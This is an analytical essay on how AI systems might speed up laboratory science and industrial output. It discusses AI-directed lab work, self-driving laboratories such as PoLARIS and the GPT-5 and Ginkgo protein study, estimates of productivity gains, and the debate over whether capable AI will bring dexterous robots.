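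Collins's later work gives this some support. He and Robert Evans used the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to talk about a field as its experts do without being able to do its work. Collins had spent many years talking to gravitational-wave physicists, and he tested himself by answering questions about their field. Nine of the physicists compared his answers with a specialist's. Seven could not tell them apart, and the other two thought Collins was the specialist. So a person can learn to discuss a laboratory science very well without practising it. However, Collins learned through conversation, and much of what scientists tell one another never reaches the written record that language models learn from.

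*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a study in which AI agents planned and operated an atomic-force microscope, which maps a surface by touch. How well the agents answered questions about the subject did not reliably predict how well they did the work. An AI that directs experiments also has to make sense of failed experiments and blurry images. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced a test of this with 100 routine tasks, because earlier tests had relied on figures chosen for scientific papers.

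AI systems can already get physical work done in several ways, the simplest of which is to instruct a laboratory's own staff. Fortune (2026) reports that the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute have begun using Anthropic's AI agents to analyse data, label it and coordinate work, tasks that can stretch projects out for years. This is closer to assisting a principal investigator than to replacing one. The scientists interviewed in *Beyond the Desk* (2026) mostly wanted AI to stay in the background during hands-on work and to interrupt only for critical errors. They might accept more direction from a system that had proved reliable, but AI would not speed up a laboratory much if its staff ignored most of its advice.

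An AI system can also order experiments from a contract laboratory, which supplies the skilled staff or machines to run them. Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston runs experiments for drug companies, agriculture and government, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026). Buntz's *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments for Ginkgo's robots and cut the cost of making a protein to 40% below the previous best. People chose the goal, set the limits and improved some of the ingredients, so only part of the saving came from the AI.

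The third option is equipment that a user controls over the internet, such as the remote laboratories that Strateos and Emerald Cloud Lab built. But according to Nautilus, manufacturers have automated only a few hundred of the 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of scientific instrument in use, so the rest need someone in the room.

All these options avoid the need to turn novices into experts, but none removes the physical limits on research. GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots completed six rounds in six months. A better AI director might need fewer rounds, but each would still take about a month. Where people do the manual work, the number of trained staff also limits throughput.

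### Could AI direction raise physical output tenfold?

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought expect AI direction to transform far more than laboratories. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note, they estimate that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. In their scenario, manual workers wear cameras and microphones so that AI systems can monitor and advise them in real time. The same systems redesign whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar see this as the first stage of an industrial explosion, before robots take over the manual work.

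The estimate multiplies three factors. The last column of the table replaces them with more cautious values.

| Factor | Davidson and Hadshar | Their main reason | Cautious value |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average | 1.5 |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average | 1.3 |
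| More manual workers | 2 | People whose office work AI has taken over switch to manual work | 1.6 |
| All three together | 12, rounded to 10 | | about 3 |

Multiplying the factors makes sense only if they are independent, and the first two are not. Top firms are productive partly because they hire better workers and own better machines. Suppose a top firm produces three times as much per worker as an average one, its workers are 1.5 times as good, and its machines make each of them 1.3 times as productive. Better organisation then accounts for a factor of only about 1.5. Multiplying the full factor of three by a separate gain for workers counts the better workers twice and treats the machines as something advice can provide.

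Economists try to avoid this problem by comparing how much different plants produce from the same labour, machines and materials. Chad Syverson found that within a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. If productivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, raising every plant to the 90th percentile would increase average productivity by only about a third. The cautious value of 1.3 comes from this calculation.

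The third factor assumes that doubling the number of manual workers doubles output, but each new worker adds less if they have to share the existing machines. In a standard economic model where labour accounts for two-thirds of costs, doubling the workforce without adding machines raises output by about 1.6 times. Night shifts could reduce this problem by using machines that now stand idle. Former office workers would also be beginners, which conflicts with the first factor's assumption that the average worker becomes as good as today's best.

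The cautious values could also be too low. Davidson and Hadshar point out that AI might make workers and firms better than any that exist today. In that case, present gaps would set no upper limit on the gain, and we couldn't use them to estimate its size. Even a threefold increase would equal about 55 years of economic growth at 2% a year. But it would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

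### Whether advice closes the gaps

Productivity gaps between workers or between firms don't show whether the less productive ones could catch up by taking advice. The best-known experiment on firms suggests that advice helps, though by much less than a factor of three. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave randomly chosen Indian textile plants months of free help from management consultants. In the first year, productivity rose by 17% relative to plants without this help. Years later, the plants had dropped about half of the new practices. AI advice would be much cheaper and could continue indefinitely, so it might do better.

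AI advice could also widen the gap between stronger and weaker performers. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya phone access to an AI adviser based on GPT-4. On average, it made no clear difference to their business results. Owners whose businesses were already doing well benefited, while those who had been struggling did worse. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a better one might avoid giving harmful advice, but the owners still had to decide which suggestions to follow, as the laboratory novices did.

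There is very little evidence on AI that watches people do manual work and corrects them as they go. The clearest example is LabOS, a pair of camera glasses from researchers at Stanford and Princeton. A model trained on more than 240 videos of laboratory work analyzes the camera's video and displays a warning if, for instance, the wearer is about to put a sample in the wrong place. According to OhmyNews' *천재의 시대는 끝나고 AI 장비의 시대가 온다* (2026), a report by a citizen journalist, the developers say that within a week, complete beginners wearing the glasses produced data that one of the professors could not tell from an experienced researcher's.

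Unlike a chatbot or a YouTube video, the glasses respond to what the wearer's hands are doing, but they depend on the AI understanding what it sees. When the Los Alamos team tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear, it often told people to press a red button on machines that had no red button, and the volunteers found it distracting. The team switched to a text-based model for the study itself. The version that could see was an older model, and newer ones may be much better at recognising equipment.

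The report on LabOS mentions no control group, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the glasses. Novices can do well without such help. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult for novices, since people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded.

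## Laboratories run by AI and robots

When an AI system directs people, the number of trained workers still limits how many experiments a laboratory can do. An automated laboratory uses machines for most of this work, and they can run overnight. So far, each of these laboratories can do only a narrow range of experiments, and people still do much of the preparing, loading and repairing.

### How the loop works

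The cycle is easiest to follow in a small system. PoLARIS, at North Carolina State University, makes nanoplatelets, which are light-emitting crystals shaped like sheets and only billionths of a metre thick. Going by NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*, the loop has six steps:

1. **Goal.** Researchers choose the starting chemicals and ask for the brightest crystals that contain no lead or other heavy metals.
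2. **Choice.** Software picks a recipe, meaning the amounts, the temperature and the reaction time.
3. **Translation.** The recipe becomes a set of instructions for the machines.
4. **Execution.** The machines produce a tiny moving droplet in which the crystals form.
5. **Measurement.** Instruments record how brightly the crystals glow.
6. **Update.** The software adds the result to its model of how the recipe affects brightness, then goes back to step 2.

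PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes on average. It can do this because its crystals form quickly and are quick to measure.

### How software chooses the next experiment

Many automated laboratories use Bayesian optimisation. The software uses existing results to estimate how well each untried recipe would do and how uncertain that estimate is. It can then calculate the recipe's expected improvement, the average amount by which the recipe would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero.

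Suppose the brightest crystals so far score 60, and the software is comparing two recipes. Recipe A is equally likely to score 60 or 64, and recipe B is equally likely to score 40 or 70.

| Recipe | Average score | Possible gain over 60 | Expected improvement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 62 | 0 or 4 | 2 |
| B | 55 | 0 or 10 | 5 |

The software would try B, even though B's average score is lower than the best result so far. A bad result would waste one experiment, while a good one would give the laboratory a much better recipe.

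When researchers want to find out why something happens, the best experiment is the one that should give them the most information. Suppose a reaction has stopped working because one of eight bottles is contaminated. Finding it by replacing one bottle at a time would take a little over four tests on average. Replacing half of the remaining suspect bottles in each test would always take three, because either result rules out half of them.

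A language model can also propose experiments from its general knowledge. GPT-5 did this in its first round with Ginkgo's robots, before it had seen any results.

### From a plan to machine instructions

Before a robot arm can carry out an instruction such as "warm the sample for five minutes", somebody has to specify which tube to move, which heater to use and when to close the lid. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, this can take a scientist and an engineer weeks for a single experiment, according to PNNL (2026). The laboratory has developed an AI agent to work out these details.

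*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where language models write the code to run experiments on DNA and RNA. One agent reads the instruments' manuals and turns each function into a short command, such as one that sets a heater's temperature. The agent used these commands to write working code for a test that detects a particular genetic sequence, but without them it could write only a general outline that no machine could run. Without being asked, it added a step to close the tubes before heating them. It also found that its first draft would have measured empty wells.

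Ginkgo was more cautious. Smith, Wong and colleagues explain in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that Ginkgo's staff wrote all the machine instructions and GPT-5 only filled in the recipes. Software then rejected any recipe the robots couldn't make. Only two of the 480 sample plates GPT-5 designed had serious flaws. In one, a unit conversion error left every well containing only two sugars.

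### What recent systems have done

Machines have been running experimental loops for about two decades. *Infrastructure First* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known examples. Adam, a "robot scientist" that studied yeast, could start up to 1,000 experiments a day. Later, a mobile robot chemist completed 688 experiments in eight days while searching for a better catalyst. The main differences in newer systems are that they use language models and take on more complicated procedures.

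| System | Task | Reported scale | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoLARIS | Find brighter lead-free crystals | 120 experiments in 12 hours | Chose the chemicals and the goal |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Make a protein more cheaply | 29,527 recipes in six rounds over six months (about 36,000 with other tests) | Wrote the machine instructions, prepared and loaded supplies, improved some ingredients |
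| AutoDNA | Make, copy and read DNA | More than 9,300 machine steps, using over 20 instruments, in its most complex task | Set the goals and their order of priority |
| Chalmers yeast system | Explain how yeast responds to chemical stress | 1,933 hypotheses, with tests on five amino acids | Set the scope, moved sample plates, restocked supplies |

GPT-5 and Ginkgo worked on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture containing the contents of broken-up cells rather than in living cells. Their best recipe made a test protein for $422 a gram, down from the previous record of $698. The result had not been peer reviewed when Yellowstone Public Radio reported it. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory set the earlier record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

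It is hard to say how much of the saving came from GPT-5. The cost per litre of mixture fell by about 23%, and each litre produced 27% more protein. Cell extract and DNA had made up more than 90% of the earlier recipe's cost, so making everything else free would have achieved less than half of the reduction in cost per litre. Most of the reduction must have come from using less extract and DNA, and the standard protocol fixed the amounts of both. GPT-5 may deserve more credit for the extra protein. But after the third round, the team improved the extract and the DNA, and before the fourth it also gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the earlier record. Performance then jumped, but there is no way to tell which change mattered most.

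Faster thinking by GPT-5 would have saved almost no time. The model took about an hour to analyse a set of results and propose new experiments, and the reactions usually ran for 20 hours. Yet the six rounds took six months, with the last three taking only two months in total. Much of the time not spent on analysis or reactions presumably went on filling plates, preparing ingredients and fixing problems. For example, identical mixtures at first gave very different results, and staff had to change several stock solutions.

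AutoDNA's main achievement was to match human experts without their help. It builds DNA one letter at a time, and its first attempt added each letter correctly 93% of the time. Over five more rounds, it increased this to about 98% by changing the washing liquid, adding a detergent and using higher concentrations of several ingredients. That improvement would raise the share of 100-letter strands with no errors from less than one in a thousand to about one in eight.

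The Chalmers system, in Sweden, has gone through the whole cycle of being wrong, finding a better explanation and testing it. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) used it to search for links between yeast's chemistry and its ability to survive stress. It first predicted that glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid, but the experiment didn't support the proposed mechanism. The team fed the measurements back into the software, which suggested another compound, aminoadipate. Yeast treated with formic acid then grew about 7% better for each added millimole per litre of aminoadipate, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*. The discovery is modest, but the team believes nobody had shown this effect before.

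### Why more experiments may not mean more discoveries

The clearest gains so far are in throughput. Liu and colleagues describe a robot arm that tests water quality. Each test takes about as long as it would take a person, but the arm completes 40 to 45 tests a day, compared with 12 to 15 for a skilled operator, because it doesn't need to stop.

Recursion, the drug company whose candidate REC-994 disappointed in trials, can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week on cells, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* As with faster drug design, the value of these experiments depends on how well cells in a dish predict what happens in patients. If the number of experiments were the main limit, the industry would have far more drugs.

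The best-known dispute over whether high throughput produced discoveries concerns A-Lab. Its developers announced in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. In 2024 the chemists Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and their colleagues examined the products and concluded that none was a new material.

Their main objection was that the crystal structures predicted for A-Lab's targets gave every element its own fixed position, whereas in real crystals different elements often share positions at random. Many of the products looked like known compounds with shared positions. A-Lab identified its products by comparing their X-ray patterns with the predictions, and the critics thought its software was not yet reliable enough to tell these known compounds from the predicted ones. The developers later corrected the paper and lowered the count to 36.

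That would still be quick work even if none of the compounds was new. But the dispute shows how weak measurement can spoil an automated loop. Software that mistakes a known compound for a new one will record a success and choose its next experiments based on that error. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists similar dangers in biology, including contamination, mixed-up samples and failures that produce no error message. A person at the bench might notice that a liquid has turned cloudy, but a machine will detect this only if somebody has given it a way to check.

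People in the industry also disagree about what holds discovery back. OpenAI writes in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that in much of life science "the bottleneck is iteration". According to Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, credits the protein result to round-the-clock experiments and shared data, not to GPT-5 being smarter than scientists. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, which builds AI for scientific reasoning, told Scientific American that most Nobel-worthy discoveries are "intelligence-limited". He thinks brute force will find a slightly better drug but not the next breakthrough.

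Each of them has something to sell, but they may be talking about different kinds of research. Improving a recipe with a clear score takes many rounds of testing, while connecting two fields for the first time may take one good idea and a few experiments. If Beam is right, physical access limits the biggest discoveries less than it limits routine improvements.

### How many experiments good choices save

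Researchers can measure the value of the software's choices by running the same search twice, once with the software and once with a simpler method. The usual measure is the acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = experiments the simpler method needs ÷ experiments the software needs

Both searches have to reach the same target. If 1% of all possible recipes are good enough, a laboratory picking at random needs 69 tries for a 50% chance of finding one. A search with an acceleration factor of six would need about 12.

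*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed published results and found that these labs reduced the number of experiments needed by a median factor of six. The reduction tends to be larger when there are more ingredients or settings to vary. In one case, software cut the number of experiments needed to find the best catalysts by a factor of up to 20.

These figures probably overstate the advantage over a human scientist. The most common comparison is with random choice, which no competent chemist relies on. Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies, but only about 40% had measured the benefit, and teams with impressive results may have been more likely to report them.

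Most of the comparisons also took place on a computer. The software selected from a table of completed experiments, so it never had to handle a blocked tube or a bad batch of chemicals. Physical comparisons are rarer but also encouraging. In one, a team making films for solar cells tried 85 sets of conditions, and the software found four times as many good films as a method that spread the tests evenly.

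Running fewer experiments doesn't always save time. Suppose random search needs 600 experiments and the software needs 100, each lasting a day. If the laboratory can run 600 at once, random search takes one day, while the software takes 100 days if it needs each result before choosing the next experiment. Laboratories can avoid most of this delay by choosing experiments in batches, as GPT-5 did, but the software then learns less from each experiment. The acceleration factor therefore matters most when experiments are expensive or the laboratory can run only a few at a time.

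GPT-5's work with Ginkgo has no acceleration factor, because the team didn't compare it with another method. The closest they came was in the first three rounds, when another language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs to rank them before testing. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores, and costs kept falling in the next two rounds, when the team no longer used the scoring.

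### Whether a gain in one task carries over

A sixfold saving in one search would speed up a whole field only if most of its other slow steps allowed similar savings. Even then, in the earlier example of a ten-year project with six years of physical work, cutting those six years to one would only double the project's speed unless the thinking also got faster.

Smith and colleagues tested one of their best recipes on twelve other proteins. Only six appeared clearly in a standard laboratory test, although a more sensitive test detected nine. Other proteins may therefore need their own searches, which should be quicker if the robots, instructions and ingredients are already in place.

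The size of the container also mattered. The robots screened recipes in tiny wells, while the record-breaking measurement used larger tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture. Of the six top recipes, the one with the lowest cost in tubes produced the least protein in the wells. Six recipes are too few to establish a pattern, and the measurements varied a lot. But if results in wells are a poor guide to results in tubes, running more tests in wells will help less than one would expect from the number of tests.

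*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) tests whether AI systems can investigate unfamiliar problems in general. Rowstron and Chadha, who work at the British government research funding agency ARIA, built five virtual worlds covering chemistry, physics, genetics, ecology, and cause and effect. Each world had about five invented laws unlike those on Earth. An AI system called Albert had up to 24 hours to discover the laws by experimenting with simulated instruments.

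GPT-5.5 found all five laws in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In physics, genetics and ecology, neither found more than three, and there were some laws that no model found. The scores count the best of three attempts and ignore false claims, so a system could propose false laws without lowering its score. But scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, and newer models may do better still. The simulated instruments never broke or ran out of supplies, so the failures came from choosing or interpreting experiments badly. On this evidence, reasoning was still one of the limits on AI-driven science in mid-2026.

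In a second test, AI systems mixed 40 ingredients to make the best material, and lost marks for every experiment after the first 15. Letting them write their own software or keep notes on strategy helped surprisingly little. When they could write software, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments, compared with 35 for GPT-5.4. Those 124 additional experiments would cost about $62,000 in a laboratory that charged $500 for each, though in a simulation they only lower the score.

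### What keeps people at the bench

Benchling, a company that sells laboratory software, has a useful way of dividing up the work that remains. Its president, Ashu Singhal, told R&D World that experiments fall into rough thirds:

- repetitive tests that a laboratory should automate itself
- work that makes sense to send to an outside laboratory
- one-off experiments that may never repay the cost of automating them

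This estimate comes from one executive, who presents no data for it. If each third took an equal share of a project's experimental time, and the experiments had to run one after another, making the first third instant would make the experimental work at most 1.5 times as fast. Making the first two thirds instant would triple its speed.

The size of the last third depends on how long it takes to set up a machine. Suppose an experiment takes a person an hour by hand, and programming a robot to do it takes three working weeks, or 120 hours. Automation saves labour only if the laboratory repeats the experiment more than 120 times. If an AI system cuts the programming to eight hours, the threshold falls to eight repeats. Translation agents like those at Pacific Northwest and in AutoDNA could therefore make many more experiments worth automating, provided the machines can physically do them.

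Robots often can't do the physical preparation that experiments require. In *Position*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe most laboratory automation as brittle and suited to a single task, and say that robots still struggle with transparent containers and delicate handling of liquids. In the neuroscience laboratory where Grace Chahyadinata operates on mice, people have to place each anaesthetised animal in a frame without hurting it. Much of this work depends on the tacit knowledge that makes laboratory work hard to teach. General-purpose robots might eventually take over this preparation.

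Breakdowns are another reason to keep people nearby. A-Lab runs overnight without staff, but a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container can stop it. A graduate student gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras from bed and tries to fix the problem. When the laboratory was new, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button.

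Few scientists yet see much benefit from AI in laboratory work. R&D World reports a survey by the Pistoia Alliance, a nonprofit for the life sciences industry, in which only 1% of professionals said AI was valuable in the "wet lab", where people handle chemicals and living material. About 13% saw value in automating experiments and other scientific workflows, compared with 54% for preparing regulatory documents and reports. The survey is better evidence of how AI is used now than of what it could do, since a company can start using a chatbot within a day but may need years to build an automated laboratory.

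Equipment is also expensive. Michelle Lee, whose company wants robots to use ordinary centrifuges, told Nautilus that an automated centrifuge costs about $80,000 and an ordinary one about $2,000. A Ginkgo system at Pacific Northwest cost $47 million, but Liu and colleagues built their water-testing station with about $10,000 of hardware.

Sharing can spread these costs. Ginkgo now lets outside researchers order experiments from $39 a run. Kelly says that staff, space and equipment make up 95% of the cost of conventional research, and that automation could produce ten times as much data per dollar. Even by his figures, if chemicals and other supplies account for the remaining 5%, experiments that use the same supplies can't become more than 20 times cheaper. Cutting costs further would require making experiments smaller, as PoLARIS does with droplets, or running fewer of them.

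### Who should get the laboratory time

If AI systems propose far more experiments than laboratories can run, somebody has to decide which ones go first. AutoDNA's software already does a simple version of this. When two users need the same heater, it moves one user's experiment to another machine that can hold the same temperature. It also combines similar experiments, which in one test cut the total time from about 24 hours to less than seven.

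Better scheduling works well until a laboratory gets too many requests. Queues can then affect results as well as delay them. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some reactions meant to last 20 hours stayed in the incubator for up to 30.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a market in which AI agents and human scientists would trade laboratory time, data and ideas. Each agent would have to judge whether an experiment was worth its price. Suppose an instrument is available for ten hours. One agent wants all ten for an experiment with a 50% chance of producing a result worth $10,000. Ten other agents want an hour each, for experiments with a 10% chance of a result worth the same amount. The long experiment is worth $5,000 on average and the ten short ones $10,000 in total, so the agents with short experiments should be willing to pay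 more per hour.

Agents could easily exaggerate these estimates, and one that always claimed a 90% chance of success would win too much time. The DeepMind researchers suggest that agents build up reputations that others can verify. This should work better for experiments that take days than for those that take years, because with slow experiments an agent could make many exaggerated estimates before the first results came in.

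A market would also favour projects with rich backers. The researchers accept that not every scientific result has a price, and that markets may neglect research that benefits everyone. Public laboratories could reserve time for such work. The US National Science Foundation is putting $20 million into a shared laboratory for polymer research, also called PoLARIS, with more than 20 automated stations at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory. According to UChicago News' *AI-powered robotic labs at UChicago, Argonne receive $20 million NSF grant*, the laboratory is meant to let researchers without expensive equipment run experiments remotely, but someone will still have to choose among their proposals.

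The DeepMind researchers also want to put a price on negative results, which scientists often leave unpublished. The Chalmers system shows how these results could save laboratory time. It proposed that the amino acid proline would help yeast resist formic acid, then found contradicting measurements in its own database, from an earlier experiment that had used proline as a control. It therefore gave the new experiment a low priority. If laboratories shared such results, AI agents could avoid repeating one another's failed experiments.

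None of these arrangements directly adds capacity. High prices would encourage companies to build more automated laboratories, but for many kinds of experiment they would first need robots that can do the work.

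## Whether capable AI will bring capable robots

Automated laboratories still depend on people for much of their physical work, as do most factories and building sites. Damon Binder thinks AGI would change this, because an AI that could do every office job could also operate robots. Many roboticists think handling objects is a separate problem and will take much longer to solve.

### From remote work to robots

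Binder makes the argument briefly in his August 2026 essay on the industrial explosion and at length in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*. It has four steps:

1. AGI can do every job that a person can do remotely.
2. Some people already operate machines remotely, so AGI could operate them too.
3. Remotely operated machines have done skilled work for decades, so the hardware is good enough.
4. Robots have therefore lacked only a good controller, which AGI would provide.

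The first step is true by definition, because Binder uses "AGI" to mean a system that can do essentially all remote work. If flying a drone counts as remote work, an AI that can write software but can't fly a drone isn't AGI. Binder accepts that someone could define the term to cover only programming and paperwork, but he doubts AI will develop that way, since jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move. The argument doesn't establish when robots will arrive, because AI might do nearly all desk work for years before it can operate a crane.

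For the third step, Binder points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. They have also built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles and performed surgery through robots. These examples show that machines can do skilled work under human control, but they don't show how quickly machines can do it.

In March 2026, Positronic Robotics launched PhAIL, a public test that measured speed on one simple job, moving items from one bin to another.

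| Who or what moves the items | Items per hour |
|---|---:|
| A person with bare hands | 1,331 |
| A person controlling a robot arm remotely | 330 |
| The best of four AI models, controlling the same arm | 64 |

A person working through the arm is about four times slower than one using their hands, and the best AI model is about five times slower again. An AI that controlled the arm as well as a person does would be about five times faster than that model, but still about four times slower than a person using their hands. The remaining gap comes from the arm, its two-fingered gripper and the remote controls, so control has not been the only limit on this task. An AI connected directly to the motors might do better than a human operator, so the operator's rate of 330 an hour is a lower bound on what the hardware can do.

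Binder also argues that an automated industrial economy would need less dexterity than people assume. He leaves out jobs such as waiter, doctor and babysitter, and considers only those needed to build and supply more factories. He classifies more than half of the tasks in these factory-building and supply jobs as ones that would either disappear or need only a computer. Another 6% involve operating vehicles and cranes, and 8% involve inspecting things or reading instruments. The remaining 33% require movement and manual skill. About half of this work is in factories, a third is outdoors, and the rest is installation, maintenance and repair. He guesses that a few percent of all the tasks would be beyond today's machines even if AGI controlled them.

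### How current robot models work

The leading general-purpose systems are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on huge numbers of images and texts, so it can recognise a towel and understand "put the towel in the bin". They add a part that outputs movements, then train the whole system on recordings of people operating a robot remotely. The model learns to predict the operator's next action from the camera images.

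While the robot works, the model receives the latest images and outputs a short series of commands, such as turning a joint by a few degrees or closing the gripper. The robot carries out some or all of them, the cameras take new images, and the model outputs the next series. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a single model that controls several kinds of robot and that output 16 actions at a time in tests.

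A robot that carries out 20 commands a second takes 0.8 seconds to carry out 16. That is fast enough for moving a spoon, but a glass can slip out of a gripper in less time. A remote worker writing a report doesn't have this problem, because the report doesn't change while the worker thinks. The weakest part of Binder's argument is therefore the step from computer work to tasks that involve touch and force.

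Binder agrees that the largest models are too slow to control fine movements. He expects a large model to decide what to do and a faster system to carry it out, as in robots from Google and the humanoid robot company Figure. He adds that future AI may run so much faster than people that speed stops mattering.

An AI can be very good at desk work without having a fast controller that can grip a glass with the right force. Somebody, perhaps the AI itself, has to train that controller. Binder thinks this is manageable because a grasp takes only a second or two, so a fleet of robot arms could practise vast numbers of grasps. If he is right, AI would need a good deal of physical access to the world before it could gain much more access.

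### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has been improving animals' senses and movement for hundreds of millions of years but produced abstract reasoning only recently. We find walking across a room easy because our brains do the difficult part without our noticing.

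The history of robotics fits this pattern. Rodney Brooks (2025), in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, recalls that a computer-controlled arm at MIT was already stacking blocks in 1961. Sixty-five years later, AI can prove new theorems, but a model called ACT failed all five attempts to stack a block in the main robot test in *VLA-REPLICA* (2026). ACT is an older model that researchers use for comparison, and other models may do better.

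The paradox describes which tasks have been hard for computers so far, and some of them have become easier. Recognising objects in photographs was as difficult for computers as handling objects until researchers trained models on enough labelled images. Roboticists disagree about whether the same approach will work for movement.

### The shortage of robot data

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. Training a robot requires video matched with the robot's exact movements, and the largest set of such recordings he knew of totaled about one year. He writes that at this rate, a robot with as much training data as ChatGPT would be 100,000 years away.

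Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, is illustrating the size of the gap rather than predicting a date, since companies can collect data faster. Ten thousand robots recording around the clock would produce 100,000 years of data in ten years. Paying people $30 an hour to operate them would cost about $26 billion. The largest technology companies could afford that, but the data would also need more variety than 10,000 robots folding the same towels would provide.

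Nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models do. They may need less, because they start with what the underlying model has learned from text and images. Children become skilled with their hands after a few years of practice, though Moravec argues that evolution gave them a long head start.

Researchers are also trying to get data without paying an operator for every hour. Simulation already works well for teaching robots to walk or do backflips, but it works badly for handling objects because the result depends on friction and on tiny changes in shape where surfaces touch. Goldberg says an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. One reader of Binder's series replies that building a better simulator mostly takes programming and physics, so AI could help long before AGI. That seems likely, though researchers would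 still have to check the simulator against real objects.

Video is far more plentiful. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, and Figure and Tesla both plan to train their humanoids on video of people at work. But ordinary video doesn't record how hard a person grips, and Goldberg says researchers can't yet recover precise finger movements from it.

Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that already do useful work. Parcel-sorting machines from Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels. That is about 500 parcels for each hour of data. The machines drop a parcel a few times an hour, a failure rate of roughly 1% or less. The machines combine AI with conventional engineering, in which people write down the geometry and physics of each step.

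Ambi's record shows that a robot can be fast and reliable when its job is narrow. It provides less evidence about general-purpose robots, since most of the data is about parcels. Goldberg expects companies to expand from one task to similar ones, as Ambi did from sorting parcels to stacking them. He thinks general-purpose robots will eventually arrive but doesn't say when.

### Brooks's objection about touch

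Brooks thinks that collecting more data won't solve the problem because robot companies are collecting the wrong kind. The human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Other nerves sense stretching, vibration and the force in the muscles. Remote operators feel very little of this through a robot, and videos contain none of it.

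He describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches and took about four times as long.

AI has learned speech, images and text from huge amounts of data, but Brooks argues that people had already worked out how to record the important part of each signal. Telephone engineers, for example, knew which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch, so AI may not be able to learn it in the same way. Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing. Most learn which movement to make in response to what their sensors detect at that moment, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

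Brooks concluded in September 2025 that humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away from their first profitable use. Six months earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called it a "few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips for robots and Brooks's company makes warehouse robots that compete with humanoids.

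The match experiment doesn't fully support Brooks's conclusion, because the woman did light the match. A robot that works nonstop at a quarter of a person's speed does about 42 hours of human work a week, roughly one full-time job. However, the woman could still feel with the rest of her hand, and she had a lifetime of practice. Brooks also thinks robots trained by current methods won't learn many of these tasks at all, and he says his argument isn't about speed.

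### Designing the work for machines

Binder accepts that robot hands are much worse than human ones, but he thinks most production doesn't need good hands. People who have lost an arm have farmed and welded with a prosthesis made of two metal hooks, with almost no sense of touch. A factory can also mount a tool directly on a robot arm, so nothing has to grip it. Automatic screwdrivers already detect a badly started screw from the resistance to turning.

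Engineers can redesign the product as well as the robot. Brooks himself gives the example of warehouses, which use suction cups to pick up parcels. Over the years, sellers have moved to soft packaging that the cups can grip more easily. Binder expects the same approach to work for repairs. If equipment consists of modules that a robot can unplug, the robot only has to swap the broken one, and the difficult repair can take place on a workbench.

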